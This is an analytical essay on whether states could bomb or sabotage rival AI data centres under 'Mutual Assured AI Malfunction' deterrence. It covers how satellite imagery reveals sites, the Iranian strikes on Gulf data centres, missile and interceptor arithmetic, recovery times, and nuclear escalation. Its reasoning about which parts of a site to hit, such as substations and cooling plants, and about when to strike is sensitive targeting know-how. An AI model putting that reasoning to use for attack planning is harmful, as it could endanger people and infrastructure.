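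To succeed, an attack on a rival's AI data centres would need to destroy a much smaller share of its targets than an attack on a nuclear arsenal would. Destroying 80 percent of a rival's AI computers would seriously harm the project, even though the rest could keep running. If an attacker destroyed 80 percent of a nuclear arsenal, each surviving missile could still destroy a city within the hour, so the strike would probably bring disaster on the attacker.

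The argument also assumes that AI computing is concentrated in a few places. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, so developers prefer to put them close together. When the research group Epoch AI launched its public database of large sites (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*), 13 American sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.) That is a lot of computing for 13 sites, but more than four-fifths of the total was elsewhere.

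An attacker may be able to sabotage data centres without missiles. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of American data-centre security, warns that the United States relies on Chinese factories for key components, many of which China could compromise. Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, writes that an unredacted version of the study circulated inside the Trump White House. A spy inside a data centre could both damage the equipment and report what the computers were doing.

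### What the CNAS report recommends

In September 2026 several news outlets reported that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research group, wanted the United States to consider bombing Chinese data centres. They were referring to *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a CNAS report published on 27 August. Its author, Jacob Stokes, was a national security official in the Obama administration. He imagines a world in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs as well as people on a wide variety of tasks, is imminent or already exists.

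None of his nine recommendations calls for a strike. The closest is for the United States to hold a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. He also recommends preparing to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, finding a better way to track progress towards AGI, and opening diplomatic channels with China about AI.

Stokes writes that a country that had fallen behind could sabotage the leader's systems by infiltration or cyberattack, and that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). He thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He describes bombing as the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war (in French in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime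 qu'il est temps d'envisager*).

According to 蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), a Taiwanese news article, Stokes said at an online event in early September that the Pentagon and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to judge whether extreme measures were necessary. The measures he discussed ranged from diplomacy to physical strikes on the data centres that train and run AGI.

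Stokes therefore wants the government to study a strike, but does not propose one. Much of the coverage missed this distinction. For example, an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database is titled *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*.

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, said that attacking data centres because of what China might do with them would be extremely reckless. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, replied in *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标* (2026) that China should respond by hitting American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific region and targets in the United States. Hu wrote as a retired journalist, and no Chinese official has publicly made the same threat.

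### What gives a large site away

As of September 2026, the largest AI data centre in operation was Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. Epoch AI estimates that the site's computing equipment can draw 946 megawatts. Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat, which the operator has to remove continuously. The cooling machinery stands outside or on the roof, where a satellite can photograph it.

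The power supply is just as conspicuous, because a site this size needs high-voltage lines and a large substation, or its own gas turbines. Construction is also visible, and a foreign intelligence agency has many months to notice it. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, which is very fast for a building project.

Epoch AI estimates a data centre's capacity largely from satellite images of its cooling equipment. Its analysts identify the equipment and use a model of it to estimate how much power the computers inside could use. They check the estimate against building permits and company statements. TechSpot reports that, by Epoch AI's analysis, Meta's Prometheus complex in New Albany, Ohio, draws about 691 megawatts and has cost $18 billion so far.

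Estimating a site's computing power from its electrical power also requires knowing which chips it uses, because chips differ in how much computing they do per watt. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates a Huawei site near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia at 170 megawatts, about 81,000 H100-equivalents and a capital cost of $6.4 billion. The estimate draws on satellite images, company disclosures, and the supply and efficiency of Huawei chips. An error about which chips are inside would change the computing figure even if the power figure were right.

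Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, had only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, though it has about 18 percent of the power. Horinger therefore needs roughly two and a half times as much electricity for the same amount of computing, mostly because Huawei's best chips are less efficient than Nvidia's. This makes a Chinese site easier to see than an American one of equal capacity. The difference would also mislead an attacker who ranked targets by power supply alone.

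The comparison is awkward for Americans who like the idea of MAIM, because if concentration makes a project vulnerable, the most vulnerable project is American. China would have to lose more than a dozen sites like Horinger to lose as much computing as the United States has at one site in Tennessee.

Permits and company announcements are less reliable than photographs, and a government could falsify them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check, with future AI agreements in mind. The same images would be equally useful for targeting a strike.

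A single database entry may also contain many separate targets. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* counts buildings as one data centre if they share an owner or operator and are near each other, usually less than ten kilometres apart. An unconfirmed second phase at Horinger could bring the campus to 50 buildings, which might require dozens of aim points.

### Which site, and when?

An attacker hunting mobile missiles needs to know where each launcher was a few minutes ago, but a month-old photograph, which anyone can buy, is enough to locate a data centre such as Colossus 2 or Horinger. AI that analyses images faster would therefore add almost nothing to an attacker's ability to find these sites.

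Armies want AI sensing mostly for finding targets other than data centres. In April 2026 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, told senators that China saw AI as a way to find targets quickly by combining data from many sensors (Washington Times, 2026). That speed matters a great deal against ships because they move, but hardly at all against a building such as a data centre.

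It is much harder to tell which building matters. Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) cites a Chinese institute's finding that by mid-2024 China had built or announced more than 250 AI data centres, spread across every region. Cooling equipment shows how much power the computers can use but not what they are computing, and the same chips can train a model and later answer users' questions.

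Suppose analysts think there is a 60 percent chance that the leading Chinese model is being trained at one site, a 20 percent chance that it is at a second and a 10 percent chance that it is at a third. If the United States bombs only the first site, it attacks a nuclear power with a 40 percent chance of missing the model. To have a 90 percent chance of hitting it, the United States would have to bomb all three.

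A site's power use might help show whether it is training a model or serving users. During training, thousands of chips work and pause together, so power use can swing within seconds, whereas demand from users tends to rise and fall over the day. A satellite that passes overhead for a few minutes is poorly suited to recording either pattern. A sensor on the power line or an intruder in the site's network would do better, and an employee who knew the training schedule would do better still. AI could help sort through stolen files and intercepted messages, but spies would have to obtain them first.

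An attacker might also struggle to time a strike. Stokes warns that the arrival of AGI may be neither a single event nor visible from outside. An attacker could then know exactly where a model was being trained but not whether it was the one to worry about. Stokes also doubts that AGI is as central a goal for China's AI developers as it is in Silicon Valley.

Smaller sites would be harder to find. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines the Chinese company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. If each chip and its supporting equipment used two kilowatts, the cluster would need about 100 megawatts, roughly a tenth as much as Colossus 2. Many factories use that much power, and some look similar to data centres from above.

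AI could be more useful for finding data centres than for finding missile launchers, because buildings don't move. Suppose software searches images of 10,000 industrial sites and wrongly flags one in a hundred. Analysts could spend months checking the 100 false alarms against power connections, deliveries and staff. The same error rate would cripple a search for launchers disguised as lorries, which could move before analysts had checked them. Even for data centres, analysts could not tell from the images alone how many real ones the software had missed.

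*DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, contrasts finding a rival's AI data centres with finding a nuclear programme. A nuclear programme needs enrichment plants and leaves radioactive traces, while an AI project needs computers, electricity and experts, which dozens of places around the world already have.

So far, there is only speculation about whether anyone has hidden a large AI site. Webster suggests in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that a military complex under construction near Beijing could conceal one, but he acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there. He adds that China would try to hide the evidence if it had a covert AGI programme there. That is true, but it would be equally true of any other site, so it is not a reason to suspect this one.

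An underground 100-megawatt data centre would still need a power supply and somewhere to send its heat, though its builders could put it beside a power station or a steelworks, where neither would stand out. Foreign analysts could also compare the number of chips China makes and imports with the number they can account for. A large gap would suggest a hidden site, though it might only show that smuggled and warehoused chips are hard to count.

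### The attacks in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, during the American war against Iran, Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services, in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Brookings' *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas* reports that Amazon confirmed structural damage and power interruptions. Water from the fire-suppression systems damaged more of the equipment.

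A small warhead can disable a hall full of computers without destroying it, because water from the building's own safety systems may cause some of the damage.

The loss of a training site, however, is harder to recover from than an outage at a cloud company. Amazon's customers who have kept copies of their data in other countries can run their software on its computers there, so some can recover long before the damaged building is repaired. A developer that has put hundreds of thousands of chips in one place to train a model has few spare sites of that size.

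Iran's purpose is uncertain. Its state media said the Revolutionary Guards had targeted the Bahrain facility because it supported American military and intelligence operations. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* offers another plausible motive. Gulf governments have spent heavily to attract foreign technology companies, and the attacks damaged the region's reputation as a safe place to invest. If that was the aim, almost any foreign-owned data centre would have been a suitable target, and Iran did not need to know what its computers were doing.

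Stopping a particular AI project would be much harder than what Iran did in striking Bahrain and the Emirates. Bahrain and the main Emirati cities are only about 200 kilometres across the water from Iran, while Horinger and Colossus 2 are each more than 500 kilometres from the nearest coast, behind the air defences of a major power. Iran was also already at war with the United States, and neither of the countries it hit has nuclear weapons. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* notes that most American and Chinese data centres are on home soil, which protects them from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks.

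The Gulf attacks are good evidence that data centres are fragile and that a government at war will hit them. They provide little evidence about whether a bomber or cruise missile could reach one deep inside China or the United States, and none about whether a president would order such a strike.

### Air defence, dispersal and hardening

A government that wants to protect its data centres knows where to put the defences. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls the continuity of computing a national security priority, because a growing number of government and military systems depend on it.

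If an attacker fires 20 cruise missiles at a site and each has a 10 percent chance of getting through, two will arrive on average, and the chance that at least one arrives is 88 percent. If a single hit on the main substation is enough to disable the site, the defence will probably fail. If the attacker needs three hits, because each group of buildings has its own power and cooling, its chance of success falls to about 32 percent. Spare equipment can therefore protect a site as well as extra interceptors can.

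An attack would cost far less than the site it destroyed. Twenty missiles at roughly $2 million each would cost about $40 million, against $6.4 billion for a site like Horinger. The defender would also have to protect every important site, because the attacker can choose which to strike. The Modern War Institute article raises concerns about an economy that depends on a few dozen very large campuses. Firing two interceptors at each of 20 missiles would take 40 interceptors, so giving 30 campuses that much protection would take 1,200. The United States would struggle to spare that many. According to a summary in CNAS's *Featured Reports*, the war with Iran took a tremendous toll on American munitions, including the best missile interceptors.

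Dispersal protects an AI project less than it protects a nuclear force. The table below assumes that the project divides its computers equally among several sites, and that the attacker has an 80 percent chance of disabling each site, independently of the others.

| Number of sites | Chance that the attacker disables all of them | Chance that it disables at least half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
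| 3 | 51% | 90% |
| 5 | 33% | 94% |
| 10 | 11% | 99% |

Dividing the project among ten sites makes it very likely that some of it would survive an attack, which would be enough for a country that only wanted to retaliate. But it also makes the attacker almost certain to disable half the computers. Dispersal therefore protects an AI project only if the project can continue with the remaining computers, or if the number of targets would deter the attacker.

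Spreading chips across distant sites also means they take longer to exchange results. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* describes a Chinese network that began operating in December 2025, links 40 cities and is said to achieve 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data centre. Introl sells data-centre services, and the figure does not show that anyone has trained a leading model across the network. But if training across the network proves that efficient, developers will have much less reason to build the enormous campuses that the MAIM argument relies on. An attacker would then have to find a larger number of smaller sites, or cut the cables between them.

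Hardening a data centre with thicker roofs, and walls around the transformers and cooling units, would give some protection against drones like those Iran used, but less against stronger weapons. In June 2025 American B-2 bombers flew to Iran undetected and dropped GBU-57 bunker-buster bombs on its buried nuclear facilities. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the raid did significant damage, and that Chinese state media voiced fears that China's own underground nuclear sites were vulnerable to a similar strike. But China's air defences are far stronger than Iran's, which Israel had been bombing for more than a week before the raid.

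Even a very deep data centre is vulnerable at the surface, because it needs power lines and a way to release heat. An attacker that could not reach the computers could target the cooling plant instead. Without cooling, AI chips running at full power have to shut down within minutes.

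## Would destroying the data centres stop the project?

A government that bombed a rival's AI data centres might want to end the rival's project, or only to delay it. To end it, the attacker would have to keep the rival from rebuilding for as long as the rival wanted to try. Delaying it would take much less destruction, but the value of a delay depends on what the attacker does with the extra time.

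If the aim is to lead in AI, the outcome also depends on how the rival responds. Suppose the attacker is six months behind, sets its rival back a year, and so moves six months ahead. If the rival then bombs the attacker's data centres and sets it back a year too, the attacker is six months behind again. A country that expected to lose the race might still accept an exchange that hurt its opponent more than itself. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the American research organization RAND, compares this to giving up a rook to take a queen in chess.

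### What survives an attack

A trained AI model is a long list of numbers, called weights, that anyone with access can copy like any other file. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Developers also save copies during training so that they can restart after a fault. An attack on the data centres would destroy the model only if every copy was stored there, and developers have good reason to keep one elsewhere.

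A surviving copy of the model would need far fewer chips to run than it took to train. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 of them could hold the two-terabyte model. Serving millions of users or running a large workforce of AI researchers would take many thousands of chips. A country that lost its data centres could therefore keep its best model but be unable to make much use of it.

Most of the researchers would survive too, because few of them work in the data centres. They would still have their code and know which methods had worked, so they could redo a training run without repeating the failed experiments that came before it.

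Many chips outside the largest sites would also survive, and a government could requisition those that normally serve customers. Suppose the leading developer has 20 percent of its country's AI computing, and an attack destroys 70 percent of the national total, including everything the developer had. If the government gives the developer 90 percent of what is left, the developer will have 27 percent of the old total, more than before the attack. Those chips would be scattered and poorly suited to one large training run, and other businesses would lose computers they depend on. A government that had just been bombed might accept both drawbacks.

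Chinese companies can also rent computing in other countries. An attacker would have to bomb a third country to destroy those computers, although Washington might cut off access by pressuring their owners. American companies also have sites abroad, but the Iranian attacks in the Gulf showed that these can be more exposed than sites at home.

Many Chinese developers publish the weights of their models for anyone to download. No attack could destroy every downloaded copy, and a project that had lost its own files could restart from one. It would lose any progress made since that model was published.

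Because weights are so easy to copy, a country that is behind may prefer stealing them to bombing data centres. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model, and could use it to stay competitive. But Delaney notes in his later review that China might not keep up even with the same model, because it has fewer chips. A defender of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) replied in a comment on the article that theft is arguably a form of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two countries.

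### How long the delay would last

One measure of the damage is how long the victim would need before it could again train the best model it could have trained the day before the attack. That time depends on the share of its computing power that the attack destroys, how fast new chips arrive, and how fast better software reduces the computing needed for a given result.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If a country's total grows at the same rate, it doubles every nine months. An attack that destroyed every chip in the country would then set it back only nine months, provided that deliveries continued and the country had somewhere to install the new chips.

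The effect of software is harder to measure. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the computing needed to train a model of given ability falls several-fold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects lower estimates of roughly threefold to fourfold. At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* arrives at a sixtyfold fall. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.)

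In the formulas below, *f* is the share destroyed, *s* is the yearly software gain and *t* is the time in years. If deliveries continue, the victim recovers when (2.5^t − f) × s^t = 1. If no new chips arrive, it recovers when (1 − f) × s^t = 1. The table gives the results for *s* = 3 and *s* = 10.

| Share of computing destroyed | Deliveries continue, threefold gain | Deliveries continue, tenfold gain | No new chips, threefold gain | No new chips, tenfold gain |
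|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 months | 2 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 80% | 5 months | 4 months | 18 months | 8 months |
| 90% | 5 months | 4 months | 25 months | 12 months |

By this estimate, stopping new chips matters more than destroying a few more of the existing ones. If deliveries continue, destroying 90 percent of existing chips instead of 80 percent adds less than a month to the recovery. If software improved sixtyfold a year, a country that lost 80 percent of its computing and received no new chips would still recover in under five months.

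The real delay could be longer, because the largest data centres take up to two years to build and investors might not pay for new ones that an enemy could bomb. Researchers also need chips for their experiments, so software would improve more slowly after an attack. But the delay could also be shorter, because the table leaves out requisitioning, which could give the leading project most of its computing power back within weeks. The table's growth rate is a world average. China has trouble importing the best chips, so it might fall somewhere between the two halves of the table.

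The victim would still be behind after it recovered. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train the leading language models grows fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest training runs elsewhere would grow about elevenfold during an 18-month recovery. A delay could therefore be very valuable to an attacker that kept building without interference, but the victim would have strong reasons to interfere.

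To stop deliveries, an attacker would have to blockade or destroy chip factories. Only a few factories make the most advanced AI chips, and most of them are in Taiwan. If China destroyed those, it would greatly harm the American supply but also lose the Nvidia chips it still imports or smuggles. The United States could bomb China's own chip factories, which are on the mainland.

### When to strike

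An attack on factories works best early. If a country's computing doubles every nine months, half the chips it uses at any time arrived in the previous nine months. An attacker that stopped production nine months before its rival was ready to train a superintelligence would deprive the rival of half the computing it would have had. Stopping production one month before would deprive it of only about 7 percent.

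Attacking data centres causes a longer delay if the attack comes late, because new chips gradually make up for the ones an early attack destroys. If deliveries continue and software improves threefold a year, destroying 80 percent of the rival's computing just before the crucial training run would delay it by about five months. The same attack six months earlier would delay it by three months, and a year earlier by two. The attacker therefore has to know how close the rival is to that run.

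Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a state could know when to attack a rival's AI project. Unlike a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable, AI progress is gradual, so a country can move towards superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify an attack.

MAIM's advocates propose an "intelligence recursion" as one threshold, meaning that a large fleet of AI systems is designing the next generation of AI with no human involvement. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this is about the last point at which anyone could react. Automation is already increasing step by step, and even a model's developers struggle to predict what it will be able to do. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI replies that this is circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

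In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would leave time to intervene. They also argue that a vague threshold can deter. American generals have said they would respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without specifying how destructive, and nobody appears to want to test that threshold.

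The comparison with cyberattacks is weaker than it seems, because everyone would know within minutes if an enemy shut down the power grid, but a company could automate its research without any outward sign. A vague threshold also makes the attacker's decision harder. Its leaders would have to start a conflict based on an intelligence estimate, knowing that an early attack might gain almost nothing.

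### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make mutual assured destruction work. They think MAIM clearly lacks four, including a clear threshold and reliable attribution of attacks. They doubt it has the other three, including confidence that the threatened attack would succeed.

Hendrycks and Khoja call this the wrong test. A state that threatens retaliation needs weapons that survive a first strike and needs to know who attacked it, but a state that threatens to sabotage a dangerous AI project needs neither. The threat can deter even if nobody learns who carried out the sabotage, because the developer still expects to lose the project. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon.

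They are right that sabotage does not need a surviving second-strike force. But Wildeford and Delaney's more important objection is that the victim could deter the sabotage by threatening to retaliate. The comparison with Iran does not resolve this objection, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to use in response to the American attacks, while the United States and China both have them.

MIRI thinks sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it. Its paper draws on first-hand experience of war games in which the United States and China covertly sabotaged each other's AI programmes. This slowed both sides, but neither had to stop. A handful of games is weak evidence about what real governments could do, though the result is consistent with the recovery times in the table.

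A government may accept a delay if it believes that superintelligence would bring it permanent security or world domination. MIRI warns that the attacker would then have to threaten something worse, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, and that war would become more likely. It would rather set the threshold much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Foreign governments could monitor both more easily, but the world would wait longer for some of AI's benefits.

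In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not have to prevent superintelligence to be useful. It is meant to delay the most dangerous projects for some years, until governments can agree on inspections and enforce limits. A developer that expected sabotage would also have to spend money on protection instead of research. If it rejected every warning and request for inspection, other governments would learn something about its intentions.

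The best argument for threatening data centres is that an attacker might achieve a temporary delay, but this argument depends on the victim agreeing to negotiate. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a RAND political scientist, fears that the threat would produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other so closely that it might mistake ordinary progress for a bid for dominance. Bombing could also convince the victim that it needed superintelligence to defend itself, and make it move the work to secret military sites.

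Mazarr also argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. That is very likely true of China, which has few ways to bomb the American mainland with conventional weapons. The United States has bombers and cruise missiles that can reach China, but hitting hundreds of targets there would take a long campaign. An attacker that wanted only a short delay could choose far fewer targets, as long as it could tolerate the victim's response.

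Delaney estimates about a 25 percent chance that such threats or attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. He multiplies three figures, all his own judgements: a 70 percent chance that China expects an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 percent chance that it then sabotages American AI effectively, and a 60 percent chance that Washington backs down rather than risk a world war. By the table's estimate, a single attack would cause a six-month delay only if it also interrupted the supply of chips, so his second figure may be too high unless China is prepared to attack repeatedly.

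RAND's analysts would rather make AI projects harder to attack. Mazarr recommends dispersing, hiding and hardening parts of the American AI industry, along with formal promises by both countries not to attack each other's projects. He thinks superintelligence will arrive unevenly over many years, so there would be no single moment when a rival had to strike or accept defeat. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also put resilience first in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, which they say is not a strategy for winning the race.

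Both camps appeal to the Cold War but draw different lessons from it. Hendrycks and Khoja want AI projects to remain vulnerable, so that no country can safely try to dominate the others. Mazarr says this reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, which kept the peace because neither superpower could gain by striking first. But he plays down a drawback of resilience, which is that if a project is safe from sabotage, its rivals lose one of the few ways they have to slow it.

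### Missiles and data centres compared

| | Attack on a nuclear force | Attack on AI data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Can the targets hide? | Mobile missiles and submarines can | The largest sites cannot |
| How much must the attacker destroy? | All or nearly all of the force | Enough to cause a useful delay |
| What can the surviving part do? | Each missile can destroy a city | Continue the project more slowly |
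| How quickly must the attack finish? | Within minutes | Over days or weeks, if necessary |
| What happens to the victim's nuclear weapons? | Few or none remain, if the attack succeeds | All of them remain |

Most of these differences make data centres an easier target than nuclear forces. But unlike a successful disarming strike, a successful strike on data centres leaves the victim's whole nuclear arsenal intact, so the attacker slows its rival but remains as vulnerable to retaliation as before.

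Nuclear retaliation for the bombing of a few data centres would be an enormous escalation, and the attacker might doubt that its victim would risk it. China has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, which would rule out such a response if it kept its word. The United States has made no such pledge, and Wildeford and Delaney point out that its 2018 nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack. The victim could also respond with conventional weapons, such as by bombing the attacker's own data centres or military bases.

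Mueller thinks crippling either country's AI industry would take more than a few small strikes, and that nuclear weapons do much to discourage larger attacks. Below some threshold, an attack would carry little risk of a nuclear response, but neither side can be sure in advance where that threshold is.

Delaney ranks the possible attacks by severity. Cyberattacks are the least severe, followed by covert sabotage, such as hiring criminals to cut cables, and the assassination of leading researchers. Conventional missile strikes rank higher, and nuclear attacks rank highest, including exploding a weapon high above the country to destroy electronics across a wide area. He expects China to be much less willing to use the most severe methods.

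The attacks least likely to start a war also do the least damage. The usual model for covert sabotage is Stuxnet, malicious software that attacked Iranian uranium centrifuges. MIRI estimates that it wrecked about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have affected. If an attack destroyed 11 percent of a country's AI computing, new chips and a threefold yearly improvement in software would make up the loss in about three weeks. Corrupting a training run without the developer noticing could waste much more time, but developers monitor their runs closely and can go back to an earlier saved copy.

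To hold a rival back for long, the attacker would have to keep attacking. If each attack bought five months, a delay of nearly three years would take seven of them. If each had a 5 percent chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 30 percent. The attacker could reduce the danger by starting with cyberattacks and leaving time to negotiate, but a rival that knew more attacks were coming could use that time to disperse its chips.

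### If AI could expose the nuclear forces

A government might accept such risks if it thought its nuclear weapons were about to become useless because of the rival's AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI could undermine mutual assured destruction by locating submarines and mobile launchers. Hendrycks and Khoja add that if only one country had superintelligence, it could develop new weapons, including missile defences, faster than others could respond.

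On this view, the data centres matter because they could produce the means of a disarming strike. A country that expected to lose its deterrent would have to attack them while its nuclear weapons would still make the victim hesitate to retaliate. Miles Brundage, an AI policy specialist who wrote another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that a state in this position may feel compelled to strike first.

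The political scientist James Fearon argues in the same collection that AI is unlikely to give anyone high confidence in a disarming strike. Such an attack would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. If it depended on 1,000 independent steps that each worked 99.9 percent of the time, the chance of all of them working would be 37 percent. Backup systems would improve the odds but would also add hardware and software that could fail. Even a very intelligent planner could not calculate the true odds, because the necessary information would not exist until the attack took place.

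Fearon also expects the defender to adapt. It could choose its movements at random and cut its command systems off from outside networks. He reports a suggestion to put missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Baikal in Russia or Qinghai in China, where foreign navies could not follow them. A cyberattack on the command system would probably disable it only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons. Delaney thinks that even a superintelligence would struggle to disable every weapon, and that dozens of warheads might survive.

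Hendrycks and Khoja could reply that nobody can be sure what a superintelligence would be unable to do. Fearon concedes that his argument would fail if, for example, AI could control people's minds. But he answers that if we assume AI could have any power that physics does not forbid, we can imagine endless threats and have no way to plan against them.

Even if Fearon is right, a frightened government might disagree with him. Mueller argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AI than on what it can actually do. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to attack.

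After training such an AI, its owner would probably still need time to build the sensors and weapons it designed before using them to disarm anyone. A rival could use that time to protect its missiles, which would be much less dangerous than bombing the data centres of a nuclear power. Once the new sensors were working, bombing the data centres would not destroy them, although it might slow the software that analysed their data.

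The two attacks could also happen in the opposite order. If the United States could destroy all of China's nuclear weapons, it could then bomb China's data centres without fear of nuclear retaliation. Thirty large AI campuses would add few targets to an attack that already needed more than 1,000 warheads for the silos alone. The difficult part would still be finding every mobile missile and every submarine at sea.
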